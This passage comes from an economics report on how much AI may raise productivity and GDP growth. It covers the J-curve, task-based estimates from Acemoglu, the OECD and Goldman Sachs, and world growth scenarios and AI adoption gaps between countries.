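The first drop, from 180 to 30 per cent, is about what we would expect if coding were only part of the work. Suppose a team spends 36 per cent of its time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with customers. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, each release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 0.77, of the time it used to, so the team can make 30 per cent more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could make only 56 per cent more.

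This limit would disappear if AI also made the other work 2.8 times as fast, and releases would then rise by the full 180 per cent. But in S&P Global's survey, only 22 per cent of companies' AI projects are meant to produce a system that works entirely on its own, so the speed of most projects will still depend on people.

The second drop, from releases to downloads, has more to do with demand. People have limited time for new apps, and a new one often takes users from an old one. When that happens, the gain is only the difference in quality between the two. Downloads miss software that firms write for their own use, but that software also adds to GDP only if it helps the firm produce more or better goods, or use fewer resources.

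Finally, programming is a small part of the economy. If software developers produced 2 per cent of US output, a 30 per cent rise in what they produced would raise the total by 0.6 per cent. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 points of growth a year, too little to stand out from ordinary revisions to the growth figures. Larger effects would need similar gains in many other kinds of work, and companies are still learning how to get them. In S&P Global's survey, only 37 per cent of the AI projects that firms had launched in the past year were running and delivering value.

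Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on calls with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), though the effect is not clear in national data. These statements are weak evidence that AI is raising productivity, since companies that have spent a lot on AI have good reason to tell investors that it is working.

### The productivity J-curve

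One explanation for the missing gains is that they are real but don't show up in the statistics yet. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a new technology, firms first have to invest in retraining staff, reorganising work and cleaning up their data, but statisticians record little of this investment as output. Measured productivity therefore dips or stagnates at first and then rises steeply, like the letter J.

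Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For three years, three of them stop producing and work on introducing AI instead. Measured output falls to 97, although all 100 are doing useful work, because statisticians don't count the work on AI as investment. In the fourth year the three go back to their old jobs, and the new methods make everyone 6 per cent more productive. Measured output rises from 97 to 106, an increase of more than 9 per cent, which overstates the gain.

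Unmeasured investment can hide faster growth year after year only if it keeps rising as a share of output. If it stays at 3 per cent of output, measured output is too low by the same proportion each year, but its growth rate is about right. To hide one percentage point of productivity growth a year for three years, unmeasured investment would have to rise by an amount equal to about 3 per cent of output, which in the US is more than $900 billion a year. That is more than the five largest technology companies plan to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

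If the hidden investment were all staff time, it would come to more than two hours a week for every full-time worker, on top of the time they already spent on training and reorganisation. That seems too much for most firms today. A gain of a few tenths of a point is easier to believe, so any gain hidden by the J-curve is probably modest.

The rival explanation is that the gains are small, at least so far. On this view, AI greatly speeds up some tasks, but other tasks limit the benefit, so output per hour grows about as fast as before. This fits the data without assuming any hidden investment. But steady growth doesn't prove that the gains are small, because nobody knows what productivity would have done without AI. The war and new tariffs may have reduced it, and AI could have offset the loss.

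### Which data could settle the question, and when?

It will take years of national productivity data to tell whether AI is already raising growth. If productivity growth varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, its four-year average has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of half a point. A one-point acceleration would then be just large enough to distinguish from chance after four years, so if it began in 2026, economists could detect it by about 2030. A half-point acceleration would take sixteen years to detect.

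Comparing industries could give an answer sooner. If the J-curve is right, the industries that invested most in adopting AI should have weak productivity growth at first and then pull ahead of the rest. If the gains are small, those industries should never pull far ahead. The best figures for this comparison are for total factor productivity by industry, but BLS publishes them late. It released *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* for 2025 on 20 November 2026, almost 11 months after the year ended. On the same timetable, figures for 2026 will appear in late 2027 and those for 2027 in late 2028.

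Data on how much time staff spend on training and reorganisation would also help. If that time stopped growing and measured productivity growth still hadn't picked up within a few years, it would be hard to keep believing in a hidden gain. But AI is improving so quickly that firms may have to reorganise again before they have benefited from the last round, which would delay the test.

### What if AI investment falls?

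The spending boom could end before the productivity gains arrive. J.P. Morgan estimated that AI would have to bring in more than $600 billion of revenue a year for investors to earn a 10 per cent return on the infrastructure. In the long run, that money has to come from customers who find AI worth paying for. If productivity gains are smaller than expected, investment is likely to fall too.

Investors are already nervous. South Korea's main share index fell by 5.5 per cent on 13 October 2026 as AI shares dropped across Asia, according to The Korea Times. In late November the main US share indexes were heading for their worst November since 2008. Technology firms have borrowed heavily to pay for AI, so they could find it harder to keep building if investors lose confidence.

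If technology investment fell, lower imports would offset part of the effect on US GDP. When a firm cancels an order for imported servers, investment and imports both fall, and US GDP barely changes. This is why James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, thinks that slower technology investment "wouldn't be a disaster". Taiwan and South Korea would not get this offset, because the cancelled servers would have been part of their own output.

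Falling share prices are a bigger danger for the US. In the IMF's October scenario for an AI disappointment, lower investment directly reduces US output by 0.8 per cent, according to Business Standard. When markets fall too, the US loss grows to 1.8 per cent by 2028, compared with 1.1 per cent for the world.

A loss of 1.1 per cent would be painful over two years but would lower average world growth over ten years by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The loss would be greater if investment stayed low, because firms would then have less computing power to run AI and develop better systems. Firms that already had useful systems could keep using them, so productivity might keep rising even as the spending boom collapsed.

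## Why do some estimates put AI's effect at a fraction of a point a year?

National statistics can't yet show how much AI is raising productivity, so many economists estimate its future effect from the bottom up. They divide the economy into tasks, such as drafting a contract or fitting a boiler. Then they estimate how many of these tasks AI can do or speed up, how many of those tasks firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for, and how much it will save on each one. They multiply these figures together to get an estimate for the whole economy.

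This task-based method produced the lowest figure in the World Bank's collection, 0.07 of a percentage point a year, as well as estimates ten times as large. Economists who use the method mostly agree on the arithmetic but disagree about the numbers to put into it.

### How savings on single tasks add up

The method relies on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task becomes cheaper, TFP for the whole economy rises by roughly the cost saving multiplied by the task's share of output. With many tasks, the contributions add up:

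growth in TFP ≈ *s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + … = Σ *s*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of task *i* in output, and *c*ᵢ is the proportion by which its cost falls.

Suppose translation accounts for 5 per cent of output and becomes 20 per cent cheaper. TFP then rises by about 1 per cent. The gain depends little on how much more translation people buy at the lower price. It is exactly 1.01 per cent if they buy the same amount as before, and 1.12 per cent if they keep spending the same share of their income on it.

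The theorem assumes competitive markets, in which firms already use workers and machines where they are worth most. Moving a few of them between tasks then makes almost no difference to output, so for small changes economists can count the direct saving and ignore any such moves. Replacing the translator with AI (automation) has the same effect on output as using AI to help the translator work faster (augmentation), as long as the saving is the same.

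### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied four numbers, all for the United States.

The first is the share of work that AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues had asked the AI model GPT-4 to judge how much of each of about 19,000 work tasks AI could do, allowing for software that developers might build on top of language models. Acemoglu treated a task as exposed if AI could do more than half of it. He weighted occupations by their share of US wages and found that exposed work made up 20 per cent of the total. He assumed it made up the same share of output.

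Many of these tasks may not be worth handing over to AI. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, software that interprets images, and estimated that using it would save money on only 23 per cent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied the same percentage to all tasks exposed to AI, which leaves tasks that account for 4.6 per cent of output.

He put the saving on each task at 27 per cent, the average from two experiments. In one, professionals who used ChatGPT to write press releases and short reports finished 40 per cent faster. In the other, an AI assistant made customer-service staff about 14 per cent faster.

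This is a saving on labour, and firms also pay for offices and computers. In the industries where exposed work takes place, labour makes up 53.5 per cent of costs, so a 27 per cent saving on labour lowers the total cost of a task by 14.4 per cent. Putting everything together:

TFP gain over ten years = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

That is 0.66 per cent over the decade, or a little over 0.06 points a year. The often-quoted figure of 0.71 per cent, or 0.07 points a year, comes from an earlier draft that put labour's share of costs at 57 per cent.

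Output would rise by more than TFP because firms would also invest more. If capital grows in step with output, Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent gain in TFP would raise GDP by 1.16 per cent. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, GDP would rise by 1.56 per cent. Even the smaller gain would be worth roughly $350 billion a year to the US.

### Larger answers from the same formula

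Aghion and Bunel (2024) put their own numbers into this formula in *AI and Growth* and got a TFP gain of 6.8 per cent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. The table below shows how each of their changes affects Acemoglu's ten-year estimate of 0.66 per cent, first alone and then together with the changes above it.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this changes | Ten-year gain with all changes so far |
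|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Share worth handing over | 23% | 50% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The biggest change is to exposure, and it has the weakest support. The figure of 60 per cent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated work by the abilities it requires. Someone whose job draws on abilities that AI has may still spend much of the day on things AI can't do. Aghion and Bunel cite two studies that looked at separate tasks, and both put exposure at just under 20 per cent. With exposure at 20 per cent and their other three inputs unchanged, the gain would be about 0.2 percentage points a year.

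Their case for the second change is better. Acemoglu's 23 per cent reflects the cost of computer vision at the time of the study and makes no allowance for later falls. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, in which case Svanberg and colleagues' own projections put the share worth automating at about half within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also assume a higher labour saving, partly because the customer-service staff's gain rose from 14 per cent in the first month with the assistant to a steady 25 per cent or so after three. The rest of the increase comes from an experiment in which programmers finished a task 56 per cent faster. Acemoglu had left this out of his main estimate because the task was unusually well suited to the tool.

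OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, put AI's effect on US TFP growth at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, extended the method to other large rich countries. They assumed a gain of 30 per cent per task, close to Acemoglu's 27, but did not scale it down by labour's share of costs. Leaving out that adjustment nearly doubles the result. They reason that a worker who finishes a report sooner also frees the desk and the computer, but this overstates the gain if the equipment sits idle rather than being put to other uses.

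The OECD economists also expect AI to spread further than Acemoglu does. They project that between 30 and about 60 per cent of US firms will use AI in their core business by 2034, depending on whether it spreads as slowly as electricity or as fast as mobile phones. If 20 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI, as Acemoglu estimates, 60 per cent adoption and a 30 per cent saving would raise TFP by 3.6 per cent over the decade. The OECD economists count more tasks as exposed than he does: 50 to 80 per cent of tasks in industries such as finance and software, and 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction. Their 2024 model also includes savings that pass from one industry to another, as when cheaper software lowers costs for the banks that buy it.

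The estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, is closer to Acemoglu's. The group projects that AI will raise US productivity and GDP by a total of 1.5 per cent by 2035 (Cunningham, 2025, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*). It puts exposure at 40 per cent of GDP, twice Acemoglu's figure, but keeps his estimate that 23 per cent of the exposed work is worth handing over to AI. It assumes that the saving per task starts at about 25 per cent and rises to 40 per cent over several decades. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.23 by 0.40 gives 3.7 per cent, the gain the group projects for 2075. The 2035 figure is smaller because AI will still be spreading and the savings will not have reached their peak.

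The highest estimate of the group, from Goldman Sachs in March 2023, is about 1.5 points a year of extra growth in US labour productivity, or 15 per cent over a decade. The bank's economists thought AI could take over up to a quarter of current work. Acemoglu's formula gives their result only if firms hand all of that quarter to AI and save 64 per cent of the labour on it.

The timing also differs. Goldman's ten years begin once about half of businesses have adopted AI, which its economists judge from history to happen some 20 years after a breakthrough. They did not say the boost would start now, although many people quote the figure as a forecast for the coming decade.

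| Estimate | Published | Country | Period | Measure | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | US | ten years | TFP | 0.06 points a year |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | US | ten years | GDP | 0.1 to 0.15 points a year |
| Penn Wharton | 2025 | US | to 2035 | productivity and GDP | 0.15 points a year on average, 0.2 at the peak in 2032 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | 2024 | US | ten years | TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year |
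| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | 2024 | US | ten years | labour productivity | 0.4 to 0.9 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | advanced economies | ten years | TFP | 0.68 points a year (range 0.07 to 1.24) |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | 2025 | US and UK | ten years | labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | 2025 | Italy and Japan | ten years | labour productivity | 0.2 to 0.8 points a year |
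| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | US | ten years after wide adoption | labour productivity | about 1.5 points a year |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | world | ten years | GDP | 7% in total, about 0.7 points a year |

The OECD economists have since raised their estimate for the US. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) models 65 American industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth, compared with at most 0.6 in their 2024 estimate.

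Some of the spread in the table arises because some figures measure total factor productivity (TFP) and others measure labour productivity. The OECD's 0.6 points of TFP and 0.9 points of labour productivity are the same forecast measured in two ways. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points of TFP would be about 1.2 points of labour productivity if converted at Acemoglu's ratio, not far below Goldman's 1.5.

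The US produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so a 0.9-point rise in US growth alone would add only about 0.2 points to world growth. Any further gain would depend on how quickly other countries adopt AI.

### Checking the answer without counting tasks

Aghion and Bunel also used a much simpler method, comparing AI with earlier technologies. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 0.8 points in the US during the computer and internet boom of 1996–2007, and by 1.3 points in Europe when industry took up electricity in the 1920s. If AI is a similar technology, these are reasonable guesses for its effect. The economist Jonathan Haskel, working from trends in investment in software, data and research, expects AI to add up to 1 point a year to labour productivity growth in the US and about 0.3 in Europe, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI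 as an innovation*.

These methods have an advantage over counting tasks because past productivity figures include the benefits of everything people eventually did with electricity or computers, whether or not anyone could have listed those uses in advance. But they rely on only two technologies, both of which raised growth, so the estimate is bound to be encouraging. Aghion and Bunel expect AI's boost to growth to fade in any case once the whole economy has adopted it.

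### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate for small changes but not for large ones. If AI cut the cost of half the economy's tasks by 90 per cent, the formula would give a TFP gain of 45 per cent. The true gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The same resources would produce 2.3 times as much as before with an elasticity of 0.5, the value Acemoglu prefers, and 5.5 times as much with an elasticity of 2. The error is negligible in Acemoglu's own estimate because AI affects only 4.6 per cent of output there.

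Repeated gains in the same tasks are worth less each time. Suppose an economy spends $20 of every $100 on legal work, AI doubles lawyers' productivity, and nobody wants more legal work than before. The cost of legal work falls to $10, which saves 10 per cent of total spending. Legal work is now $10 out of $90, so a second doubling saves less than 6 per cent. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which activities that are hard to improve take up a growing share of spending and hold back average productivity growth. Filippucci and colleagues (2026) found that this effect stays small over ten years if customers respond strongly to lower prices, or if workers and capital can move easily between industries.

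New products are a more serious omission. The theorem weights each task by its present share of output, so anything that nobody yet pays for has a weight of zero. This includes services that would be too expensive if a person had to provide them, such as a private tutor for every pupil. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks and products mattered a great deal for electricity and the internet. He leaves them out partly because they are hard to measure, and partly because he thinks the AI industry is concentrating on automation and advertising. "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" he asked in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

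He also points out that some new uses of AI may be harmful and still count towards GDP. He estimates, very roughly, that manipulative advertising, addictive social media and the contest between hackers and security firms could add 2 per cent to US GDP, three times his main TFP figure, while making people worse off. These uses belong in a forecast of measured output, though there may be good reason to leave them out of an estimate of welfare.

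Acemoglu also left out faster research, because he judged that large scientific advances from AI were unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that Acemoglu was "the prisoner of his own assumptions", and that Acemoglu's paper would be misleading if large gains arrived in years 10 to 15. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their estimate, but say faster research could raise growth permanently.

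Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, according to work that Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) review in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. The same work found that the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 per cent, so the extra papers may not bring three times as many useful ideas. Even useful ideas take time to reach production. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) extends the task-based method to include research and finds that this adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030, though it leaves out some of the ways in which AI and research could speed each other up.

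Finally, the experiments used to estimate the savings measured people working with an AI tool. If someone has to write the instructions and check the results, the time this takes limits the saving. A system that completes the task alone could save nearly all of the labour.

### Exposure is not adoption

Defenders of the low estimates reply that critics confuse AI's capabilities with how firms will use it. Acemoglu notes that fewer than 1.5 per cent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and that small and medium-sized firms, which do much of the exposed work, are slow to change. Filippucci and colleagues report that official surveys showed adoption of only 5 to 15 per cent in OECD countries in 2024. The gains may also follow a J-curve, and Acemoglu cites an earlier study of digital technology in which the flat part of the curve lasted at least 20 years. If AI follows the same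 timetable, even 0.66 per cent would be too high an estimate for the next ten years.

Acemoglu also argues that the early experiments looked at easy tasks, meaning those with a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. Boiling an egg is easy in this sense, while finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because the answer depends on the patient's history and there is no large set of confirmed diagnoses and cures to learn from. He argues that AI has to learn hard tasks by imitating people, so it will tend to perform them about as well as the average person. If firms hand over the easy tasks first, the gains will shrink as AI moves on to harder ones, a point that *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) also draws from his work.

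To estimate this, he classified 73 per cent of exposed work as easy and assumed a labour saving of 7 per cent on the rest. These assumptions lower his estimate of the ten-year TFP gain from 0.66 to 0.53 per cent. The 7 per cent is a guess, half of the saving in the customer-service experiment, and he says that nobody could yet know the real figure.

The argument about adoption has held up better than the argument about hard tasks. A better model does not remove a firm's paperwork, habits and legal duties. But the idea that AI can do little more than copy average human performance in hard tasks looks much weaker now that AI systems are solving research problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

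### Which inputs are out of date?

The 27 per cent labour saving is the most obviously outdated figure. The writing experiment used ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured professionals doing consulting, data analysis and management tasks with newer models, and found a gain about three times as large. Allowing for further progress, it projected an average productivity gain of 175 per cent over the coming decade.

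A worker whose productivity rises by 175 per cent works 2.75 times as fast, and so needs 64 per cent less time for the same task. Acemoglu's 27 per cent is a cost saving, so the figure to compare with it is 64 per cent rather than 175.

Exposure of 20 per cent is probably too low as well. It depends on GPT-4's judgement of what language models and related software could do, and Acemoglu left out every task if AI could do only half of it or less. AI systems in late 2026 can carry out long pieces of office and software work on their own, so many of the tasks he left out would now count, though much less has changed for plumbers and nurses.

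The 23 per cent is harder to judge. It looks too low as an estimate of how much work with text and code AI can do more cheaply than people, because a firm can use one general-purpose model for many different tasks. But it could still turn out to be about right as a guess at how much work firms will have handed over to AI by the mid-2030s. Of these figures, only labour's share of costs does not depend directly on what AI can do.

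The next table shows how much these changes matter, keeping Acemoglu's formula and his 53.5 per cent for labour's share of costs.

| Exposed | Handed over | Saving on labour | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| 20% | 23% | 64% | 1.6% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 23% | 64% | 3.1% | 0.3 |
| 40% | 50% | 64% | 6.8% | 0.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 53.5% | 4.4 |

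Better AI alone, in the second row, raises the effect from tiny to small. Most of the remaining increase comes from using AI for more of the economy's work. The fourth row, which seems a reasonable central case for the US today, gives the same result as Aghion and Bunel by a different route. Data on how people use AI suggest a similar or larger effect. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on use of Claude models, puts the gain at 0.7 to 1.8 points a year with the same accounting method. That may be too high, because people tend to use Claude for tasks it is good at.

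The last row shows the most that the formula can produce, if AI did all human work at no cost, and is not a forecast. The approximation breaks down at this point, because with costs 53.5 per cent lower, the same resources would produce more than twice as much, rather than 53.5 per cent more. Even this would be a single jump in the level of output, because the formula does not allow for the economy using its extra output to build more machines, or its AI systems to invent better ones.

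## Could the world economy sustain growth of five per cent a year?

World output grew by about 5 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, and again from 2004 to 2007 when countries are weighted at purchasing-power parity (PPP). At market exchange rates, growth in those later years was closer to 4 per cent.

Both booms depended on poorer countries catching up with richer ones. After the war, Western Europe and Japan rebuilt their industries with methods that American firms already used, while workforces grew quickly in most of the world. In the 2000s, China, India and other emerging economies were catching up. The World Bank estimates that potential growth in emerging and developing economies averaged 5.9 per cent a year in that decade, and expects only 4.1 per cent in the 2020s.

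The fastest long periods of growth in single countries have the same explanation. The last column of the table shows the IMF's forecasts for these countries in 2031.

| Country | Fast years | Growth per year | Forecast for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950–73 | about 9% | 0.6% |
| South Korea | early 1960s to mid-1990s | about 9% | 1.9% |
| China | 1980–2010 | about 10% | 3.3% |

All three bought foreign machines, copied foreign methods, invested a large share of their income and moved millions of people from farms to factories. Their growth slowed as they ran out of farm workers to move and methods to copy.

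A country at the technological frontier cannot grow by copying more advanced technology from elsewhere. Output per person in the US has grown by only about 2 per cent a year for more than a century. Total US output grew by a little over 4 per cent a year in the 1960s, but the workforce was growing much faster then than now. An AI boom would start in the US and other rich countries, so they would have to grow at rates that most of them last reached when they were catching up with the technological frontier.

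In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, the whole world at once repeats the strongest ten-year run of productivity growth on record, and total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 2.7 per cent a year instead of 0.8. Adding the extra 1.9 points to the World Bank's estimate of potential growth in the 2020s gives only about 4.1 per cent a year. World growth would reach 5 per cent only if firms also invested enough for capital to keep pace with output, which would turn the extra 1.9 points of TFP growth into nearly 2.9 points of output growth.

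### Turning US estimates into a world figure

Most estimates of AI's effect are for the US. To get a world figure, we have to estimate each region's gain, multiply it by the region's share of world output, and add up the results.

Countries' shares of world output depend on how one converts currencies. The IMF publishes them at purchasing power parity (PPP). At market exchange rates, the IMF projected world output of $123.6 trillion in 2026, with the US at $31.8 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. It projected $20.6 trillion for China and $4.5 trillion for India, according to Farming Portal's *The World’s Largest Economies in 2026*.

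Growth rates in 2025 imply that advanced economies produce about 60 per cent of world output. Output grew by 1.9 per cent in advanced economies, 4.4 per cent in the rest of the world, and 2.9 per cent worldwide at market exchange rates.

| | Share of world output at market exchange rates | Share at PPP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 15% |
| Other advanced economies | 34% | 25% |
| China | 17% | 20% |
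| India | 4% | 8% |
| Other emerging and developing economies | 19% | 32% |

If AI adds three percentage points a year to growth in the advanced economies and one point everywhere else, world growth rises by 2.2 points at market exchange rates (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1). At PPP it rises by only 1.8 points, because the countries with the smaller gain have more weight.

The next table adds several such combinations to the IMF's forecast for 2031, which includes almost no productivity gain from AI.

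| Extra points in advanced economies | Extra points in China | Extra points elsewhere | World growth at market exchange rates | World growth at PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.0% | 5.7% |

The second row is close to what the task-based estimates imply. A TFP gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, the central case for the US in the previous section, adds about one point to annual output growth once investment has caught up. If other rich countries matched that gain and the rest of the world got a third as much, world growth would still be well below 4 per cent.

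For the world economy to grow by 5 per cent a year, growth in the rich countries would have to rise by three or four percentage points. That is at least twice the figure from Goldman Sachs, which was the highest in the previous section. With three extra points, advanced economies would grow by 4.5 per cent in 2031 instead of 1.5 per cent. The only recent year in which they grew that fast was 2021, when they were recovering from the pandemic.

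Faster growth in the US alone could not realistically raise world growth to 5 per cent a year. If growth in other countries did not rise, US growth would have to increase by ten percentage points, to about 12 per cent a year, to reach that rate at market exchange rates. In one scenario from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, the US grows by 5.4 per cent a year, which would add only about 0.9 percentage points to world growth.

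Growth of 5 per cent is easier to reach at PPP, where the gap is 1.9 percentage points, than at market exchange rates, where it is 2.6. If poorer countries gained most, as in the sixth row, world growth would exceed 5 per cent at PPP but fall well short of it at market exchange rates.

An AI boom led by rich countries could also end a long period in which poorer countries have been catching up. The IMF expects output per person in 2031 to grow by 1.3 per cent in advanced economies and 2.9 per cent in emerging and developing ones. If AI added three points to growth in the first group and one point in the second, the rates would be 4.3 and 3.9 per cent, and the average poorer country would start falling behind again. Something similar happened in the Industrial Revolution. Britain was about four times as rich per person as India at its start and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth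 century, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

### How quickly could AI spread?

AI is spreading much faster than steam power, electricity or the internet did, according to the World Bank. One likely reason is that AI companies can deliver their systems over existing networks to existing phones, whereas electricity needed new power stations and wires.

AI may also be worth more where experts are scarce. A rich country with plenty of radiologists saves some of their time by using AI to read scans. A country with almost none gets scans read that nobody would otherwise have looked at. In Bangladesh, AI imaging has raised the number of patients whom clinics screen each day for diabetic eye disease by 40 per cent. In Ghana, a tutoring system that works by text message gave pupils nearly a full extra year of mathematics learning for as little as $5 each. (Better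 health and schooling raise output slowly, though, and much of the benefit never appears in GDP.)

AI can raise productivity in ordinary office work too. Customer-support agents in the Philippines became 15 per cent more productive with an AI assistant, according to a later version of the customer-service study that Acemoglu used.

If AI supplies know-how that poor countries lack, it could help them catch up faster. In the simple model described earlier, a country closes 2 per cent of its productivity gap with the leaders each year. Raising this to 3 per cent would add 1.4 points to annual productivity growth in a country a quarter as productive as the leaders. Faster catch-up in large countries such as India would add a good deal to world growth.

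AI use so far varies enormously between countries, and not only between rich and poor ones. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Its figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), and those for the first quarter come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) and The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

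| Country or group | Share using generative AI | Quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | over 70% | second |
| Singapore | 64.3% | second |
| France | 47.8% | first |
| South Korea | 40.6% | second |
| United States | 33.0% | second |
| Japan | 24.7% | second |
| China | 16.4% | first |
| Global North (richer countries) | 28.8% | second |
| Global South (poorer countries) | 16.2% | second |
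| World | 18.8% | second |

These are rough estimates. Microsoft relies mainly on data from Windows computers and its own products, and it has poor data for China. It may well undercount people who go online mostly by phone.

AI use grew slightly faster in proportion in the South than in the North between the first and second quarters, rising from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent, so the South is holding its relative position. The gap in percentage points widened from 12.1 to 12.6, as news reports usually point out.

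Worldwide use of AI rose by one percentage point in that quarter. At that pace, half of the world's working-age people would be using AI by about 2034. Better performance in local languages could speed this up, and Microsoft thinks it has already helped in South Korea, Japan and Thailand.

Use by firms matters more for growth. About 23 per cent of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43 per cent in the US, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, published in October 2026. Four months earlier, the World Bank had put the US figure at less than a fifth. Adoption cannot have doubled in that time, so the two US figures are probably based on different definitions of use. Neither measures how much of a firm's work AI does.

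A rough calculation suggests that a gain of three points in rich countries would go with a gain of about one point in poorer ones. Generative AI could automate 4.5 per cent of jobs in developing economies and make another 16.2 per cent meaningfully more productive, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). In high-income countries the shares are 14.2 and 18.7 per cent. AI could therefore affect about 21 per cent of jobs in developing economies and 33 per cent in high-income countries, a ratio of 0.63. People in the Global South are also only 0.56 times as likely to use AI as people in the Global North. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.35.

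Some estimates are lower still. The IMF has said that, under the right conditions, AI could make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4 per cent larger over a decade, which would add about 0.4 percentage points to growth each year, according to Daily Sabah's *AI gives lifeline to developing nations in weak growth era* (2026).

### What could keep the gains in a few countries?

Nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. In low-income countries, only one person in four used the internet in 2022. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity.

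This is a serious problem for the people concerned, but it has little effect on world growth. The countries the IMF classes as low-income developing countries have a fifth of the world's population but produce only 4.5 per cent of world output at PPP. If AI missed them completely, each percentage point of growth they lost would lower world growth by less than a twentieth of a point. China, with nearly 20 per cent of output at PPP, matters far more, as do India and the larger middle-income countries, where most people have electricity and a phone.

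In these countries the firms themselves are more likely to be the main obstacle. India has unreliable power and slow broadband in places, but its firms also use AI mostly for basic tasks. In the World Bank's surveys, firms that have not adopted AI mainly cite a lack of knowledge and high costs. One in five small firms across six developing economies uses an AI chatbot, mostly to look things up, write and translate. A chatbot that drafts a shopkeeper's letters saves some time, but it doesn't change how the shop buys, stores or sells its goods.

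Electricity spread in a similar way. Factory owners could replace a steam engine with an electric motor quite easily, but the large gains came only after they redesigned their factories around many small motors. According to Cunningham, Aghion and Bunel estimate that electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity. Rich countries face this delay too, and poorer countries must first wait for the technology to arrive.

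The IMF's forecasts already allow for ageing, so subtracting it again from AI's contribution would count it twice. But ageing explains why AI would have to add so much. In *AI vs. Demographics*, a paper for the asset manager AllianceBernstein, Fraser Jenkins (2025) estimates that slower growth in the working-age population will take 0.7 to 1 percentage point a year off growth in rich countries over the coming decade, compared with their past average. The first point or so of any AI gain would therefore only bring these countries back to their old growth rate.

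The AI industry is also concentrated in the United States and China, which have most of the leading listed AI companies and account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of AI equipment, according to The Korea Times. This affects who gains from AI more than the size of the world's total gain.

Suppose an Indian company replaces a clerk who costs $100 a week with an American AI service that costs $40. If the clerk finds another job that produces $100 a week, India's output rises by $60 and America's by $40, so world output rises by $100, leaving aside the resources the American supplier uses. If the clerk finds no work, India's output falls by $40 and America's rises by $40, so world output doesn't change.

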